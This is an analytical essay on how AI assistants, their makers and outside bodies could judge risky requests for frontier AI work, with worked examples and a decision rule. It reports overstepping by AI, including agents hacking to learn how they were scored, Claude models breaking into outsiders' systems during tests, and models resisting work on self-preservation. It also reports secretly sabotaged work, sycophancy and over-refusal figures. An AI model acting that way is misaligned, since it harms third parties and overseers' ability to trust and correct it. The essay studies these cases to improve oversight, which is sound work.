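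The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. A plan organised around malicious users would not have covered this, because no user wanted the attack. A plan that considered each agent separately might not have covered it either. A reviewer of request D should therefore ask how many agents will run at once, whether they can reach one another, and whether they can reach the internet.

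OpenAI wasn't the only company with this problem. METR's president described industry-wide patterns in the risks from AI agents to a Senate subcommittee that September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

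Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts (the records of what a model did) and announced them on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, turned up only in August, when the company was gathering material requested by METR, an outside evaluator. A stop condition with a 24-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference during those seven months, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

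These incidents aren't a reason to stop running hacking tests, because without the tests nobody would know what a model could do to a network until somebody used it against one. Most of the failures were in basic precautions that a plan could have specified and a person could have tested, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside the supposedly closed system before letting the model in.

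Cotra notes that after the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Neither company was following a published schedule, which supports the complaint that their frameworks leave the important decisions open. But the slowdowns also show that a company can be more cautious than its framework requires.

### Can a language model judge a plan?

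Language models already do some of this reviewing. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Praise from Claude would be weak evidence, because a model hiding something would have good reason to praise a report that cleared it. Specific criticism would be more useful, since a person could check it. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

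Models look more promising for searching records. After the fourth hacking case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. No team of people could have read that much. The search found all four known cases and no others as serious. But finding four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 40%, so the search may have missed others.

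Judging a proposal is different, because the work hasn't been done yet and there may be no agreed right answer. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared experts' ratings of ideas for language model research with those of AI judges. The task was to tell better ideas from worse ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The best AI judge agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time.

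Those AI judges are now several generations old, and current models may well do better. The low agreement among the experts is harder to dismiss, and it resembles the disagreement among ethics boards over the veterans' study. It makes matching an expert's opinion a poor goal for an AI reviewer, because a model could agree perfectly with one expert and still be wrong about the project.

Another worry is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The assistants gave the same text more positive feedback when the user said they liked it or had written it, and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it.

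This bias would matter a great deal for safety plans, because the person who submits a plan has usually written it and wants it approved. These assistants are also old, but the models in AISI's first study sometimes gave in to repeated automated messages, which suggests that a persistent user could get an assistant to drop even a sound objection.

An AI company could measure the bias with little effort by giving a model the same plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the verdicts. A large gap would show that the verdict depended partly on whose plan it was. The company could reduce the bias by having a separate copy of the model review the plan without seeing the conversation, and by asking it to find the most dangerous omission rather than say whether the plan is good.

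A second test, modelled on Goldman and Katz's experiment with ethics boards, would show whether the model notices real faults. The company could collect 100 plans that experts consider sound and make half of them dangerous, for example by removing the person with authority to stop the run. It could then measure the share of dangerous plans the model catches and the share of acceptable plans it wrongly flags. These measured rates could replace the invented 95% and 2% in the earlier arithmetic.

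## Who should decide: the assistant, its maker or an outside body?

Even a model that passed both of those tests and could judge a safety plan as well as any expert might not be the right party to decide. Some of the facts that matter aren't in the plan, and people take a refusal more seriously when it comes from someone with the authority to refuse.

### What each can see and do

An assistant sees the request and often the code, logs and results as they arrive, whereas a biosafety committee mostly sees a description written before the work began. NIH learned of EcoHealth's disputed virus result from a report that arrived almost two years late, while an assistant running an AI experiment would see an alarming result as soon as it appeared.

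The committee is better placed in most other ways. It knows who the applicant is, and it can inspect the building and demand a report a year later. But this takes time, and few projects are reviewed this way. The review body in the July 2026 biology policy has up to 90 days for an ordinary case, and P3CO reviewers handled four cases in eight years.

The assistant's maker falls between the assistant and an outside body. It can check who a customer is, look for patterns across many conversations and close an account, but it rarely knows what happens in the customer's laboratory.

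| | Assistant | Maker | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The request, code and results | Account history and applications | Plans, interviews and inspections |
| Can confirm identity | Usually not | Yes, for people who apply | Yes |
| Speed | Seconds | Days | Weeks or months |
| Follow-up | Rarely, once the conversation ends | Can monitor use and withdraw access | Can demand reports and return |
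| Possible conflict of interest | The research may change its successors | The user may be a competitor | Its funder may want a particular answer |

An assistant's mistakes are also more correlated than those of separate committees. Suppose 1,000 universities want to run the same harmless experiment, and each has a committee with a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it. The committees will block about 100 of the experiments. Now suppose all 1,000 universities depend on the same assistant, and there is a 10% chance that its rule wrongly blocks such experiments. Then there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are blocked, and otherwise none are.

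The average number of blocked groups is the same, but in the bad case a whole line of research stops, and no group is left to show that the experiment was harmless. A single rule is easier to fix, though. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, the change reached every Fable 5 user, whereas 1,000 committees would each have had to make the change separately.

### The case for the assistant's own judgement

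No committee reviews most AI work. A university that takes NIH money needs a biosafety committee before it can alter a virus, but the start-up in request A can begin a training run without asking anyone. If the assistant doesn't consider whether the work is dangerous, perhaps nobody outside the company will.

The assistant can also ask questions while there is still time to change the design. The user can answer in a minute, whereas a committee's question may delay a project by weeks. An assistant that looks at the content of a request can also avoid some of the mistakes of a topic filter. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the maths in a published machine learning paper. Few reviewers would have seen any danger in that request. The reader thought the weaker model's work was good, so this mistake did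 little harm.

There is some reason to doubt that assistants are good enough judges of research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers and had the people who wrote those papers grade the agents' attempts. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they were bad at deciding what evidence would settle the question and at recognising that an approach had failed.

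Reviewing a safety plan takes much the same skill, since the reviewer has to know what evidence would show that the plan works. But the agents were doing research, and finding a flaw in someone else's design is often easier than producing a good one. The study is a reason to test assistants as reviewers before relying on them.

### Does an AI have the authority to refuse?

Researchers answer to departments, ethics boards and funders, which people created for that purpose and can reform, but nobody appointed an AI model to supervise science. If a model refuses to help, the researcher may have no one to appeal to. The researcher may also have no reasons to dispute, because Claude's constitution doesn't require Claude to explain a refusal.

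A model may also be a biased judge of research on AI. In AISI's first study, two Claude models objected to work that would make models less inclined to preserve themselves. NIH bars committee members from reviewing projects in which they have a direct financial interest. A model that helps decide how people may alter its successors has a similar conflict, if it has interests.

The best reply is that declining to help isn't a veto. When a freelance programmer turns down a job, the client can hire someone else or do the work themselves. This is a good reply as long as the client has those options, but it gets weaker as teams depend more on assistants, because a company whose assistant writes most of its code can't quickly go back to writing it by hand. Freelancers also decide separately, while every copy of a model is likely to decline the same job.

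An assistant needs no special authority over science to decline a request, but the more people depend on it, the greater its duty to give them a reason and a way to appeal. The maker has to provide the appeal, because the result of asking the same model again would depend mostly on the user's persistence.

### Will the user just go elsewhere?

A refusal prevents only the harm that the user couldn't do with the next best model. If another model is just as good, the refusal prevents nothing, and the assistant loses the chance to suggest a safer design. Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3 on some AI development benchmarks, so a developer whom Claude turns away may get better help elsewhere.

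If every maker helps because its competitors would help anyway, all of them will help with projects that each would prefer nobody carried out. The next best model may also be considerably worse than the one that refuses. Dozens of models can fix an ordinary bug in training code, but only a few may be any use for an unusual and dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and the makers of those few can make a real difference by refusing.

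The argument from substitution therefore counts against refusing routine work, and against refusing when a small change to the work would remove the danger. If the assistant refuses to build the agent loop in request C, the team may switch to another model and get a loop with no human approval. If the assistant offers to build the loop with an approval step, the team may accept because that is less trouble than switching. The team could remove the step later, but someone would have to decide to.

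### Who gains when a maker restricts everyone else?

In June 2026, Jeremy Howard of Fast AI applied Anthropic's worry about acceleration to the company itself. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Howard proposed that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work but let others do so. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop moving.

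That doesn't quite follow, because a company in second place could use the leading model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. Howard's rule would then bind the new leader, but the old leader could use the new leader's model to overtake it. The rule would also work only if every likely leader agreed to it and outsiders could check what each company did with its own models.

Howard is right that restricting customers doesn't slow the leading company, because a filter on their requests doesn't reduce the speed-up that Anthropic gets from its own models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that withholding help with AI research from competitors, academics and open-source developers amounts to a "pulling up of the ladder". It also objects to a small group of people at one company deciding overnight that AI research belongs in the same restricted class as hacking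 and biological weapons.

Anthropic's strongest reply is its worry about developers with weaker safeguards. If its competitors do have weaker safeguards, helping them is riskier than helping Anthropic, and Howard's rule would give the most help to the developers least prepared to use it safely.

The reply depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors, and the evidence for that is mixed. SaferAI scored Anthropic's safety framework only one point above OpenAI's, and METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, so its opinion of its competitors isn't sufficient evidence.

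Anthropic gave Quiroz-Gutierrez two further reasons for the restriction. Its terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to build competing AI systems, and it doesn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States, for example by optimising their own chips. Each reason would justify restricting different people. The worry about safeguards applies to careless developers anywhere, the terms of service to competitors however careful they are, and the national security argument to foreign adversaries. None of them applies to a university group in a friendly country that studies how models deceive. A single filter on the topic can still restrict that group, and the group can't tell which concern it needs to address.

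Governments can overrule makers. In July 2026 the health industry outlet HLTH (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after temporary restrictions under US export controls. But a government isn't necessarily a neutral judge, because an agency that wants to use a model has its own stake in who controls it. The US defence department, for example, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give it full access to Claude.

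### Verified access

Under verified access, someone checks a user's identity and purpose once, and the assistant then gives that user fuller help. It still handles each request but no longer has to guess who is asking. OpenAI set out the principle in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026): "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, the company's public models deliberately block most cybersecurity work because the skills used to find and fix a weakness also help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, says anyone can still use the public models to review their own code or patch known problems. The models' filters may interrupt other work, such as analysing malware or confirming that an attack would succeed.

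Security professionals can apply to have these blocks reduced. The scheme has three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, each with stricter requirements than the last. Applicants supply proof of identity, describe their work and attest to having certain security controls. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It aims to reply within seven business days. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation that applies for Specialized Access.

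Approval covers only an organisation's own code and systems, so a firm that wants to use the model on a client's network has to apply again. Anthropic normally keeps the data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access. These powers partly make up for the weakness of the attestations, because Anthropic can look at what an approved customer is doing, whereas NIH had to wait for EcoHealth to send a report.

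The Life Sciences Verification Program does something similar for biologists. Anthropic says the program gives life science professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, participants can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research and development, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government.

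OpenAI also has schemes in both fields. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who join Trusted Access for Cyber must pass a government ID check. Since September 2026 they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to ordinary access. The passkey matters because an identity check does little good if someone else can take over the account afterwards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

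| Scheme | Who can join | What the company considers | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Organisations; individuals in the Defense tier only | Identity, type of work, customers, security controls | Fewer blocks on security work |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Life science professionals | Vetting in partnership with the US government | Biology safeguards that suit professional research |
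| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Individuals and teams | Government ID and account security for individuals | Access to capabilities that ordinary accounts lack |
| OpenAI, life sciences | Selected institutions with service agreements | Biosafety and security controls, among other things | A less restricted version of its services |

Little public information exists on how many people these schemes reach. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports a target of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In September Anthropic announced the first participants in its life sciences scheme without saying how many there were. Figures on how many qualified applicants either company rejects do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot calculate a false positive rate.

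The rules exclude some legitimate users. A security tester who works alone can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic, however skilled or honest. In September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include others. Even scientists who have passed a check may not get full access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan for academic laboratories whose lead researchers have proved their position, but at the time Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists on the plan to Opus models.

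Verifying who is behind a project also does little to show whether it is safe. AISI is a government body and would pass any identity check, yet its agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. OpenAI partly addresses this problem with its most specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI at first released the model to only a small number of approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Vetting customers lowers the risk of malicious use, and the training is meant to lower the risk that the model exceeds its scope during a well-intentioned test.

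### Could AI researchers have a scheme of their own?

Anthropic doesn't list a trusted access scheme for frontier AI work. In September it named two schemes for Mythos 5.1, one for security and one for life sciences. *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the product directory TrustList, lists the same two routes to the November model, plus one through Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product. OpenAI's two schemes are also for security and biology. The university group in request B could therefore prove its identity and still have no scheme to apply to.

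A small office could probably handle the applications. When Anthropic launched its hidden limit on frontier model development, it expected the affected requests to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For a maker with 300,000 organisations as customers, that would mean fewer than 300 applicants, about as many as the dual-use projects and proposals that NIH handles in a year. The visible filter that replaced it catches more harmless work, so the number could be several times higher, but that should still be manageable.

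Safety researchers would gain the most from approval. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the limit. Almost none could tell, and many were reluctant to use Fable at all. An approved researcher would at least know before starting whether a project would trigger it.

The harder problem is that many applicants would be Anthropic's competitors. A biologist can describe an experiment to Anthropic without giving away a business secret, but a start-up that wants help with pretraining would have to describe its plans and security to a competitor, which would then decide whether the start-up deserved help. An outside body could examine the application in confidence and tell Anthropic only whether the applicant had passed.

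Approved researchers would also need a separate model that still had the research skills Anthropic held back from Fable 5.2, and its maker would have to protect that model from theft.

### Auditors and review boards

Outside auditors are about to become more common. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before there are agreed standards to check the companies against.

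Much will depend on what the auditors can see and publish. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the November METR report and redacted evidence from it, and describes METR as independent but closely tied to the industry it monitors. METR still published conclusions that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic, so these ties don't make its work worthless. But an auditor that the company chooses and pays, and whose reports it can redact, is in a weaker position than the inspector general who examined EcoHealth's grants.

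An auditor can measure how well a filter works, even though it can't review millions of requests. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 4.5% of flags were correct. An auditor who examined 1,000 randomly chosen flags could estimate that share to within about 1.5 percentage points. Dangerous requests that the filter missed are much harder to find by random sampling. The reviewer in that example missed 5 among nearly 98,000 unflagged requests, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing any. To measure misses, the auditor would have to send in test requests known to be dangerous and count how many got through.

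Review boards would look at individual projects. Stanford University already has one for some AI research, the Ethics and Society Review. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the board's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme at the university. Applicants had to write a statement describing their project's risks to society and committing to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from several fields then worked with them to improve the statement, and nobody received a grant before completing the process.

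All the researchers who answered the survey were willing to use the board again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could be from 37% to 77%. Dual use was among the problems the panel raised most often. These results show that AI researchers can tolerate such a review and that many change their plans in response, but not that the changes prevented any harm. That would be as hard to measure here as it is for biosafety committees.

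Stanford's board gets its power from the grant money, as US biosafety committees mostly do. A company that pays for its own research could ignore it. Such companies do the largest training runs, so a board for frontier AI work would need some other way to bind them, such as a legal duty or a condition for buying computing power.

### Matching the decision to the level

Whoever decides should have the relevant facts and as little stake in the answer as possible. For request B, most of the facts are in the training script and the plan for storing the model, and a mistake about a small model usually does little harm, so the assistant can decide alone. It can also fix most pretraining bugs like the one in request A, unless the code shows a run large enough to produce a frontier model.

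A crash log doesn't show whether the start-up's security and testing are adequate for a run of that size. The maker could check the start-up's identity, but an outside body should judge the start-up's safeguards, because the maker may be a competitor. Such runs are rare and take weeks or months, so a review of several weeks is less of a burden than it would be for a bug fix. An outside body should also review agent loops like the one in request C when a leading developer runs them on its own models, because the developer would otherwise be judging the work it has the most to gain from.

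For the hacking test in request D, the maker can verify the evaluator and decide how much of the model's hacking ability to unlock. But it is the assistant that will be connected to the network. If it finds that the supposedly closed network is open, it should stop and tell the evaluator, no matter who approved the test. A needless pause wastes an hour or so, while an agent that continues may break into a stranger's computer. This is a reason to let an assistant pause work that it wouldn't have the authority to approve.

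## How could an assistant assess a request, step by step?

The procedure below is a construction and not an existing standard. It combines the questions that biology reviewers ask, the arithmetic of rare dangers and the lessons of AI companies' own mistakes. No company or regulator has adopted it. An assistant following it would take four steps:

1. Estimate what its help would add, and how bad and how reversible the worst plausible result is. Most requests get full help at this point.
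2. Ask the remaining users a few questions about their project.
3. Judge whether the answers fit the project, whether anyone can check them and whether they bind the user.
4. Choose a response, from full help to an open refusal with a reason.

### Published proposals

The closest published proposal covers cybersecurity. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) rates each request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer takes, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make similar requests. A company can then use the ratings in a decision tree. The strictest sample tree allows a request only if the risk is low and the benefit to defenders is at least moderate.

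Most of these researchers work at the testing firm Irregular. They had experts ignore the user's stated purpose when rating requests, because three frontier models had refused a request with one introduction but carried out the same actions with another. Ignoring the purpose is a good defence against cover stories, but the wording of a request doesn't always show what makes it dangerous. For example, a model broke into a real website during one of Irregular's own tests because of a network connection the testers didn't know about.

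*SIGMA* (2026) proposes a more general set of written rules. Under these rules, a model weighs how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether the model would cause it directly. The model must also consider the downsides of refusing, hedging or watering down an answer.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, harm minimisation, combines firm boundaries with attention to foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

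### Step 1: What would the help add, and what could go wrong?

The assistant first compares its help with what the user could do without it. Linder and colleagues use four requests to show how quickly the result can change. Scanning a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for common security weaknesses contributes a little. Writing code to exploit those weaknesses completes the main technical part of the attack. Finding real targets and running the exploit against them nearly completes the whole attack. All four requests begin with a scan of a private codebase, so a filter based only on topic might treat them alike.

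For serious harms, an assistant should compare the help it would give with what search engines and ordinary software already provide, as in the uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues use. If assistants compared themselves with rival assistants instead, each could use the others as an excuse to help.

Next, the assistant considers the worst plausible result, which is the worst one that someone who knows the field could trace step by step from the request. The worst imaginable result isn't useful, because a long enough chain of events connects any bug fix to a catastrophe. Whether the harm can be reversed matters as much as its size, because a team can delete a small model that turned out badly but can't recall weights that strangers have copied.

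The assistant needs to be more careful when it acts than when it advises. In a since-replaced version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to prefer actions that are easy to undo, and to make a backup or do a trial run before taking any that aren't.

If the help adds little, or the worst plausible result is minor and easy to reverse, the assistant helps fully without asking questions. If this step were as accurate as the reviewer in the earlier example, it would pass about 98% of requests. Roughly 2,000 harmless requests in every 100,000 would still lead to questions. If answering took five minutes per request, those users would spend about 167 hours in total, which is a much smaller burden than 2,000 refusals.

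The assistant should judge as much of the whole project as it can see, not only the latest message. Suppose 1,000 bug fixes do $1 million of good, but also $2 million of expected harm because they speed up a badly protected project. On average, each fix then does $1,000 of good and $2,000 of expected harm. But an assistant that looked at one fix alone would probably round the harm down to zero.

### Step 2: Ask a few questions

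Biology reviewers ask close equivalents of these six questions:

- What are you trying to find out or build?
- What is the worst thing that could plausibly happen?
- Would a smaller model, a simulated target or a closed network do instead?
- What will contain the model, its weights and its actions?
- Who can stop the work, and will they be watching?
- What result would make you stop?

The assistant should look in the user's files before asking anything, then ask only questions that could change its response. Two questions will often be enough.

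The question about purpose needs care, because models give the answer too much weight. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude refused one kind of experiment 15–17% of the time, but 51% when the user said it was not for research. The refusal rate for Kimi, a Chinese model, rose from 13–18% to 55%.

Mentioning a legitimate purpose can also make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer networks in an official competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation, for example that the student was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those mentions and left the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

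The user's stated purpose is more useful for choosing the other questions than for deciding whether to help. For example, the assistant can't tell whether a smaller model would be enough until it knows what the user wants to learn.

A good stop condition is specific. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends defining risk thresholds so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. "Stop if the model behaves dangerously" is too vague to meet this standard, but a team could instead use "stop if the model contacts any address outside the test network." The document also suggests setting an earlier threshold as a buffer, so that the team acts before the model reaches the dangerous one.

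If another program sent the request, or the user left a long task running overnight, there may be nobody to answer the assistant's questions. Campbell and colleagues point out that an autonomous agent can't rephrase a refused request the way a person can. In these cases, the assistant should finish the harmless parts, leave the questionable part undone and record why.

### Step 3: Judge the answers

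An answer is specific to the project if it would be wrong or useless for a different one. "We follow industry best practice on containment" would suit any project, so it doesn't help the assistant assess this one. "The model runs on one machine with no network card" describes a particular set-up that the assistant can reason about.

The assistant should then check whatever it can, because one checkable fact can outweigh two dozen unsupported statements, as in the earlier arithmetic. It may be able to read a configuration file, look up who can download a model, or try to reach an outside website from the test machine.

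An answer binds the user if breaking it would take effort or leave a trace. For example, a team that promises to spend no more than $5,000 on computing could break that promise without effort or a trace, unless the cloud provider enforces the limit. The team would then have to ask for an increase, and the provider would have a record of the request.

The quality of the writing doesn't affect the assessment. A two-line reply with a link to the access settings is more useful than ten fluent pages about a culture of safety. "We haven't decided what would make us stop" is also useful, because the assistant can suggest a stop condition and write the code that enforces it. Strong answers on other points can't make up for a missing essential safeguard, such as network isolation in a hacking test.

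### Step 4: Choose a response

The assistant has five possible responses, listed here from the most helpful to the least:

- full help
- help with named conditions
- help with the safer part of the work
- referral to verified access or outside review
- open refusal with a reason.

The assistant should normally choose the most helpful response whose benefits exceed its expected harm. In *SIGMA*, a model similarly considers partial help, a safer route to the same goal or a referral before it refuses outright.

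Limited help also has drawbacks. In an example from *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), a user wants a drone with a long range and a heavy payload to deliver medical supplies after disasters. The assistant could design for reliability and weather resistance instead, and explain why. The user would then get a less capable drone and might feel second-guessed. Since the engineering is in university textbooks, the assistant would probably have given full help at step 1.

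When an assistant refuses a request, it should name the fact that would change its decision. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) studied how models refuse requests and found that they gave no reason in 23% of refusals and an ethical reason in 70%. The reason should be specific enough for the researcher to know what to fix, such as "I won't start this test while the machine can reach the internet" rather than "this could be harmful".

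#### Why secretly weaker work is excluded

None of the five responses involves pretending to help. Secretly weakened work, like Anthropic's hidden limit, can lead researchers to abandon a good method. If an assistant secretly spoils the code for a lie detector and tests don't catch the flaw, researchers may also rely on a detector that misses lies, which is the kind of danger the weakening was supposed to prevent.

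Hidden sabotage also undermines the other responses. Users who suspect it's happening can't trust an assistant's conditions or its full help, as the accusations against Claude in November showed. OpenAI's 2025 rules required a model to tell the user what type of information it had left out and why, even when the law forced the omission. An assistant can do this without explaining how it detects misuse.

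### The decision rule

The assistant should help when

*B* > Δ*p* × *H*

where *B* is the expected benefit of helping, Δ*p* is the amount by which the help raises the probability of harm, and *H* is the size of that harm. The rule also applies to partial help. For each possible response, the assistant subtracts Δ*p* × *H* from *B* and chooses the response with the highest result. A plain refusal scores zero, because it brings neither the benefit nor the added harm.

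In an invented example, a hacking test is worth $10,000 to its users and the public. Running it on an open network adds a 2% chance of a break-in that would cost strangers $2 million. That is an expected harm of $40,000, so helping would have a net value of −$30,000. On a closed network, the test is a little less realistic and worth only $9,000, but the added chance of a break-in falls to 0.01%, an expected harm of $200. Helping with the closed version has a net value of $8,800, which is better than refusing or helping with the original.

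These numbers are rough, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If the closed network were ten times leakier than assumed, helping with the closed test would still score $7,000. Small errors matter much more when the possible harm is very large. The table shows the added probability at which a task worth $10,000 stops being worth helping with.

| Size of the harm | Refuse if the help adds more than |
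|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% |
| $10 million | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.000001%, or 1 in 100 million |

Nobody can tell whether a piece of help adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe or a 1 in a billion chance, although an expert can often tell a 10% risk from a 1% risk. The expected harm is $100,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second, so under the rule the assistant would refuse in the first and help in the second. The decision then depends on a guess, and a persuasive user can change the decision by shifting that guess.

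For a few kinds of request, a fixed limit is better than a calculation. Claude's constitution includes hard constraints, and OpenAI has hard rules that users cannot override, unlike its defaults. In frontier AI work, fixed limits could rule out helping to attack real systems without their owners' permission, or to let agents change a leading model without human approval.

Fixed limits will sometimes block harmless projects, so the list of them has to stay short. It should cover only help that contributes directly and substantially to a named catastrophe. Otherwise, the same reasoning about tiny probabilities would block nearly everything. That reasoning would also count against refusing, because refusing to help with safety research might add its own 1 in 100 million chance of catastrophe.

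### The four requests

#### A: The start-up's pretraining bug

The assistant can start with the configuration file, which in this example shows a training run on 64 chips. Leading developers use tens or hundreds of thousands, so this run can't produce a frontier model. The worst plausible result is a wasted week of computing. The assistant therefore fixes the bug without asking questions, although a filter based on topic might have blocked the request.

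If the file instead showed 40,000 chips, the assistant would ask the start-up how it will test the model for dangerous capabilities, who can copy the weights, and what result would make it stop the run.

A good answer would be: "The tests run at every checkpoint, and training halts if the hacking score exceeds the limit in our published framework. The script and the list of people with access to the weights are in this folder." The assistant can read the script to confirm that it halts the run. A poor answer would be: "Safety is our top priority, and we have robust safeguards at every stage."

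After the good answer, the assistant fixes the bug on condition that the tests stay on. It refers the company to outside review if it gets the poor answer. Most AI projects have no such review yet, so in practice the assistant would have to decline to work on this run and say what evidence would change its mind. This is the least satisfactory verdict here, because another model could probably fix the bug within the hour.

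#### B: The university group's deceptive model

Researchers have already published experiments of this kind, so the assistant's help mostly makes the work easier rather than making it possible. The model is small, and the worst plausible result is that a stranger downloads it without knowing that it lies. The assistant therefore only needs to ask who will be able to download it.

A good answer is "Only the four of us. It's in a private repository, and the word 'deceptive' is in its name." The assistant can check this against the repository's settings, and then it helps fully. If the group instead answers "This is for AI safety research, so there's no risk," the answer is poor because it doesn't address the question. The possible harm is still too small to justify refusing, so the assistant helps on condition that the group labels the model clearly. The assistant can write the label itself.

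Suppose instead that the group wants to train the model until no detector catches it lying, which could give others a way to make larger models lie undetected. The assistant asks whether the group will keep some detectors out of the training. If the group trained against all of them, it couldn't tell whether the model had become more honest or only better at hiding its lies. Instead of helping fully, the assistant now helps on the condition that the group sets aside at least one detector, restricts access to the weights and decides before training who may see the method. If the group wanted to do this to a leading model, the assistant should refer the request to outside review.

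#### C: The company's agent loop

A loop that proposes, tests and adopts its own training changes takes substantial engineering, so the assistant's help adds a lot. If the company is training a model near the frontier, the loop could adopt a change that weakens a safeguard, then build weeks of further training on it. The assistant asks whether the loop would still serve its purpose if a person had to apply each change, who that person would be, and what would make the loop stop.

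A good answer would be: "Agents can propose changes, but only Mara and Jon can merge them. They review about 20 a week. The cloud account has a daily spending limit, and the loop halts if any safety score drops." The assistant can check the merge rules and the spending limit. It should also check that the agents don't hold passwords that would let them change either, because Clymer and colleagues warn that such controls must withstand agents that try to get around them.

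"A human is always in the loop and can step in at any time" would be a poor answer. It contradicts the request, and being able to step in is different from having to approve.

The assistant can judge whether human approval would be a meaningful check by calculating how much time reviewers have for each change. A person who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each, on average. Two people who divide 20 changes between them in a 40-hour week could spend four hours on each.

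If the team gives the good answer, the verdict is to help with conditions, and the assistant builds the loop with the approval step. If the team refuses to include that step, the assistant can still build the part that proposes and tests changes, but it openly declines to build the part that adopts them, and this limit is fixed for a leading model.

If the loop instead trains a toy model on a single offline machine, the assistant helps with all of it, including automatic adoption. Programs have long tuned the settings of small models automatically, and the worst plausible result is a useless model. The assistant helps even though the scientists' red line against AI systems improving other systems without approval might forbid this if read literally.

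#### D: The hacking test on a connected system

The worst plausible result is a break-in at an organisation that never agreed to take part, and the evaluator can't undo that. This has already happened in several tests, so even if the evaluator is well known, the assistant should ask what the test would miss if it ran on a closed copy of the network, what the model can reach, how many agents will run at once, and whether they can contact one another.

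A good answer would be, "We only wanted internet access to download tools. We can install them in advance and cut the connection. Try to get out yourself before we start." A poor answer would be, "The environment is sandboxed, and we've told the model to stay in scope." Irregular's testers could have said something similar in good faith.

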